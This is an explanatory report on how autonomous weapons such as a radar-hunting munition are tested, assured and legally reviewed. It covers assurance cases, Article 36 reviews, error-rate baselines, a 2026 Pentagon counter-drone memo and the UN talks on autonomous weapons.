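In 2022, GAO expected deployed AI to improve as it received more data, but warned that it needed continuous monitoring in case new data made it worse, according to HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*. Supporters of letting weapons learn in the field can also argue that a jammed weapon may not receive an update, while the enemy can change its camouflage in a day.

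Freezing the target-selection software between approvals is still the better rule, because the test evidence then applies to the version in use. It may be acceptable for other parts to adapt. For example, a radio could learn which frequencies are free, within limits that testers have already checked. The weapon can also record new scenes for engineers to use in the next version.

Freezing a weapon's software does more harm the longer it takes to approve an update. A munition that must wait six months for a new classifier may be useless for most of that time, whereas a wait of three days might be acceptable. Medical regulators have found one way to shorten such delays. In December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that lets makers of AI medical devices get certain changes approved in advance, together with the tests that each change must pass. A similar plan for the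 munition could cover retraining on new pictures of tanks but exclude new types of target. Engineers could then release a retrained version as soon as it passed the agreed tests, without another full review.

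## How test results become a legal and safety judgement

An official deciding whether to field a weapon may receive flight records, simulator results, a proof about the runtime monitor and figures on operators' mistakes. Different teams produce this material, and it can rarely be combined into a single number, so the official needs an argument that connects the material to a decision. A lawyer also has to judge whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully.

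### The assurance case

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people in the Pentagon's digital and AI office, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. In the framework, the top claim for any system is that it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks", within a defined scope and throughout its life. Engineers split this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test or an analysis to support. They should also write down any reasons why a claim could be false despite the evidence.

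An assurance case can expose gaps between specialists' checks. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both approve the robot, but neither has tested whether a manipulated sensor signal could make it move dangerously.

Suppose a munition searches a ten-kilometre square for 30 minutes and may attack only five listed types of enemy air-defence radar. Its top claim might be that no more than one launch in 100 ends in an attack on anything else, or in an attack outside the permitted area and time. A small case for that claim could look like this:

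| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The munition accepts listed radars and rejects other transmitters | Bench tests with recorded signals; flights near real transmitters | A civilian transmitter that nobody recorded may resemble a listed radar |
| It hits the source of the signal | Live flights against radars that move, switch off or use decoys | The enemy may have a new decoy |
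| It stays within its area and time limit | Monitor tests, a proof of the safety margin, flights under jamming | A false navigation signal may mislead the monitor too |
| Each listed radar in the area is a lawful target, with few civilians nearby | Intelligence reports and recent pictures of the area | The information may be hours old |
| Munitions in service run the tested software | Version records and regression tests | A unit may load an unapproved list of signals |

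For the first sub-claim, testers might play 3,000 recordings of civilian signals into the munition's receiver and see no wrong nominations. If the recordings come from only 40 transmitters, and all recordings of one transmitter give the same result, the team has only 40 independent results. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 7% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 results were independent.

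The fourth sub-claim is the weakest part of the argument because no trial of the munition can support it. The munition senses only radio signals, so it can't detect a family in a house beside the radar. The enemy might also use a listed type of radar to guide civilian airliners. Planners can reduce these risks with fresh reconnaissance, a shorter flight or an emptier area.

Testers can claim less confidence in a combined limit than in the separate limits that make it up. Suppose they show, with 95% confidence in each case, that wrong recognition, missing the source and leaving the permitted area each happen in at most one launch in 300. The limits add up to one in 100, but each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the testers can claim only 85% confidence in the total. To claim 95%, they need about 98.3% confidence in each limit, which raises the number of failure-free trials for each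 from 898 to 1,227. Even then, the three limits use up the whole allowance of one in 100 and leave nothing for failures caused by out-of-date intelligence.

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, and this can distort their work. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that the people preparing its safety case, a similar argument, had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor had also left 40% of the listed hazards unresolved. An independent reviewer should therefore try to refute each claim, and the approving official should see every remaining doubt.

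### What a weapons review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) notes that it has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. This legal review is separate from the senior review under Directive 3000.09, which checks compliance with Pentagon policy.

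Each state reviews its own weapons. In the UK, military lawyers do this at a defence ministry centre, while Sweden uses a delegation that includes people from outside the armed forces. Article 36 does not require states to publish their findings, so outsiders can rarely check how much test evidence a reviewer saw.

Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users can't direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. They also consider damage to the natural environment. They can approve a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it near towns.

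For an artillery shell, reviewers can answer most of this from its accuracy and the size of its blast. If half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aiming point, and the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, 999 in 1,000 land within about 160 metres. The gunner chooses the aiming point, so reviewers don't need to know whether the shell can distinguish a tank from a bus.

The radar-hunting munition chooses its target after launch, so whether a commander can direct it at a military target depends on how well it distinguishes military radars from civilian transmitters. A reviewer needs to know how often it mistakes each kind of civilian transmitter for a target, and under what conditions it was tested.

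Besides discrimination data, a reviewer needs evidence of whether commanders can predict which target the munition is likely to strike. Suppose the munition never attacks an unlisted transmitter, but four listed radars are in its area and one stands beside a school. Before an attack, the commander has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, which requires knowing which radar the munition is likely to strike. Anews reports the ICRC's warning that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with the law when their effects are difficult to predict and limit. Trials in which commanders predict the munition's attacks give a reviewer direct evidence of how well they can do so.

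### When the use or the software changes

A change of use can make a review out of date even if the munition stays the same. If the reviewer approved it for open desert and the navy wants to use it along a coast, it will encounter merchant ships' radars, which the desert trials did not include. A software change, such as adding a sixth radar type to the list, can also make the review out of date.

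Under the UN expert group's working draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, wanted the group to delete "significant" because states could interpret it too loosely. Without that word, almost every correction to the targeting software could need legal review. According to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the group's chair had started using "material" in the text by September 2026, arguing that terms such as "substantially" were ambiguous.

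A measurable trigger would be harder to evade than any of these words. For example, lawyers could review the munition again whenever a replay of stored signals showed that the new version would attack something the approved version had rejected.

### How good is good enough

Neither an assurance case nor Article 36 specifies a pass mark. Officials could compare the weapon with a human soldier or an existing weapon, or set a fixed limit.

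Supporters of judging autonomous weapons against human soldiers argue that more people would die if militaries refused a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in 2009 that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because a machine doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself and feels no fear or anger. Critics can reply that a weapon with the same error rate as soldiers may make a different kind of error. If one soldier in a platoon misreads a signal, another may notice, whereas munitions with identical software may all misread it on the same day.

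Some weapons also do jobs that no soldier could do unaided, such as finding a radar by its transmissions. For these, an existing weapon is a more useful comparison, because testers can try both in the same scenes. If the new weapon is more accurate, replacing the old one should reduce harm, but harm could still rise if troops use the new one more often. Suppose an old missile hits the wrong target in 4 of 100 attacks and a cheap new munition does so in 10 of 500. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrong attacks has more than doubled. The old weapon may also have been unacceptable from the start.

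A fixed limit avoids these problems and lets testers calculate in advance how many trials they need. The objection is that one number cannot suit every attack, because the likely harm depends on where the attack takes place. The law also requires commanders to weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of each attack, so using a weapon that meets the limit could still be unlawful in some attacks.

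The human baseline is hard to measure because armies record casualties much more reliably than decisions. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24%. This figure can't be used to calculate a soldier's error rate, because nobody counted how often soldiers saw friendly troops and correctly held fire. The baseline also depends on which people testers choose. In Kahn and colleagues' experiment, cadets and members of the public scored very differently when identifying aircraft. People's sensors, how much time they have and how tired they are also affect the baseline.

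Testers can show soldiers and the weapon the same scenes, but they need many scenes to compare the two. Suppose soldiers attack 4% of civilian vehicles and the weapon attacks 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, testers need to show about 1,140 civilian vehicles to the soldiers and the same number to the weapon. If the rates are 0.4% and 0.2%, they need about 11,700 for each. The soldiers would also know they were in a test and that nobody would shoot at them.

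No state appears to have published a numerical limit on false engagements by autonomous weapons. At the UN talks, Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and other delegations were still asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required, according to a UN transcript. Arms treaties can set numerical limits, however. The convention under which these talks take place has had rules since 1996 on landmines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of the anti-personnel type may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Testers can check this by laying mines and counting the failures. But a false engagement rate also depends on which civilian objects are nearby, so a limit would have to specify them.

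The best basis for a decision is a numerical limit that officials set for a stated use before the trials, because the programme can't adjust it to fit the results. Comparing the weapon with soldiers and existing weapons can help officials choose the limit.

### The Pentagon's counter-drone memo

A memo on weapons and sensors for stopping drones, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, puts time pressure on these judgements. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the required information. Fox News reports in *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge* that a July 2025 order gave weapons boards 30 days to answer requests to arm drones.

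The memo also tells officials to reuse approvals and test results from other services and federal agencies. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. When testing indicates low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals so that troops can use the system while staff finish the longer-term documents. A rejection requires a signed explanation.

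Hegseth issued a corrected copy on 5 November. Vincent reports that it changes the lawyers' roles but keeps the ten-day limit. It removes references to a deputy general counsel who was to help with legal support and fielding reviews. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the department's counter-drone work.

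The case for the memo is that drones are already flying over American bases, and commanders face them whether or not they have an approved defence. The task force's spokesman defended "treating administrative delay as risk" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The ten-day limit starts only when the lawyers have the information, so it does not directly shorten testing. Many of the systems are also simple to review. For example, a jammer that disables a small drone over an empty runway shouldn't need months of legal work.

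Counter-drone guns that select their own targets are harder to review. A reviewer would want to know how often such a gun mistakes birds, balloons, police drones and light aircraft for hostile drones. Ten days may be enough to read a good report on this, but not to arrange new trials if the report leaves out light aircraft. If the programme office decides whether the information is complete, the reviewer may have to approve the gun with an important result missing.

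The reuse rules contain a similar risk. The rule on safety reviews sensibly applies to the same system and the same use, but the broader principle on reuse refers to commanders who face "the same threat". A desert base and a base beside a city airport may face the same drones, yet a stray shot is much more dangerous near the airport.

In February 2026, US border personnel at Fort Bliss, next to El Paso in Texas, used a Pentagon laser to shoot down what they took for drug cartel drones. The Cipher Brief reports that the objects were metallic party balloons. The next day, the aviation authority temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. The incident suggests that tests should include balloons and that a clearance for one site should not automatically apply to another. It is not evidence against a ten-day legal review, because people made the mistake and it happened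 before the memo.

The memo is reasonable for jammers, passive sensors and weapons that a person aims. It is riskier for autonomous guns. Supervised guns that defend bases can be exempt from senior review, which leaves the legal review as one of the few remaining checks. The Pentagon could reduce the risk and keep the ten-day limit by letting the lawyers decide when their information is complete, and by giving every interim approval an end date and a list of permitted sites.

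### Starting the review earlier

Wood and Hamilton propose saving time in another way, by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, which could ask for advice while they design a weapon. They argue that cutting bureaucracy can't remove the technical difficulty of testing learned software, and that many rules that look unnecessary exist because of accidents, some of them deadly. A review that begins only when a weapon is ready also finds faults late, when engineers may already have built several versions on the same mistake.

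For the radar-hunting munition, an adviser might point out in the first month that a reviewer will ask about airport radars. Engineers could then record those radars' signals before they finish the receiver. The same data would serve the legal review, the senior review and the test programme.

An adviser who has spent two years helping a company may find it hard to see the faults in its weapon, and the company can ignore the advice because asking for it is voluntary. Wood and Hamilton acknowledge that the idea is "no silver bullet". It would work best if a different lawyer made the final decision and could see the adviser's warnings.

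### What the UN talks propose

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. The December 2025 draft asked states to carry out legal reviews and to make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits through training and testing, "including realistic simulations" of the weapon in use. The draft also asked for measures against automation bias and bias in data sets. It would have prohibited using a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

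Stop Killer Robots urged caution about tests based on realistic simulations. The concern is fair because the draft included no request for states to validate simulations against live trials.

Negotiators weakened the text in the last days before the group adopted it on 4 September 2026. On 3 September, Armenia had welcomed its safeguards on reliability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, the group's chair said the remaining measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. States would still need tests to meet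 that requirement, but the text no longer mentions reliability, a property that testers know how to measure.

The text is not binding. Shortly before it was adopted, Türkiye, which is not party to Additional Protocol I, said that each country would conduct legal reviews under its own obligations. It added that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript.

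The convention's review conference ended on 21 November and left the expert group to recommend within two years whether the new instrument should be binding, according to Anews. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal treaty negotiations, and about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach.

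The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Austria, which favours a treaty, told a preparatory meeting in September that different national interpretations could undermine the law, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Russia argued at the meeting that existing law applies in full, that states should choose their own methods of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The UK and China took neither side and asked for a new mandate that others could accept.

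The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding instrument that includes its 2021 recommendations on which targets to allow, and it called on states to negotiate one in 2027 (ICRC, 2026). After the conference, it also urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

Reviewers in a national review can see secret test data that no government would hand to an international body, but a state can set a low standard without anyone outside noticing. A treaty could set a common minimum, but inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, because two munitions that look identical can run different software, and an update can change that software overnight.

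States could share test methods and scenarios without revealing how their own weapons performed. Some scenarios already exist. During the September session, the UN's disarmament research institute ran workshops in which delegates worked through realistic scenarios and accompanying legal questions, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). If the next instrument prohibits unpredictable weapons, states will also have to agree on how to measure predictability, for example by the share of attacks that trained commanders correctly forecast in a common set of scenarios.
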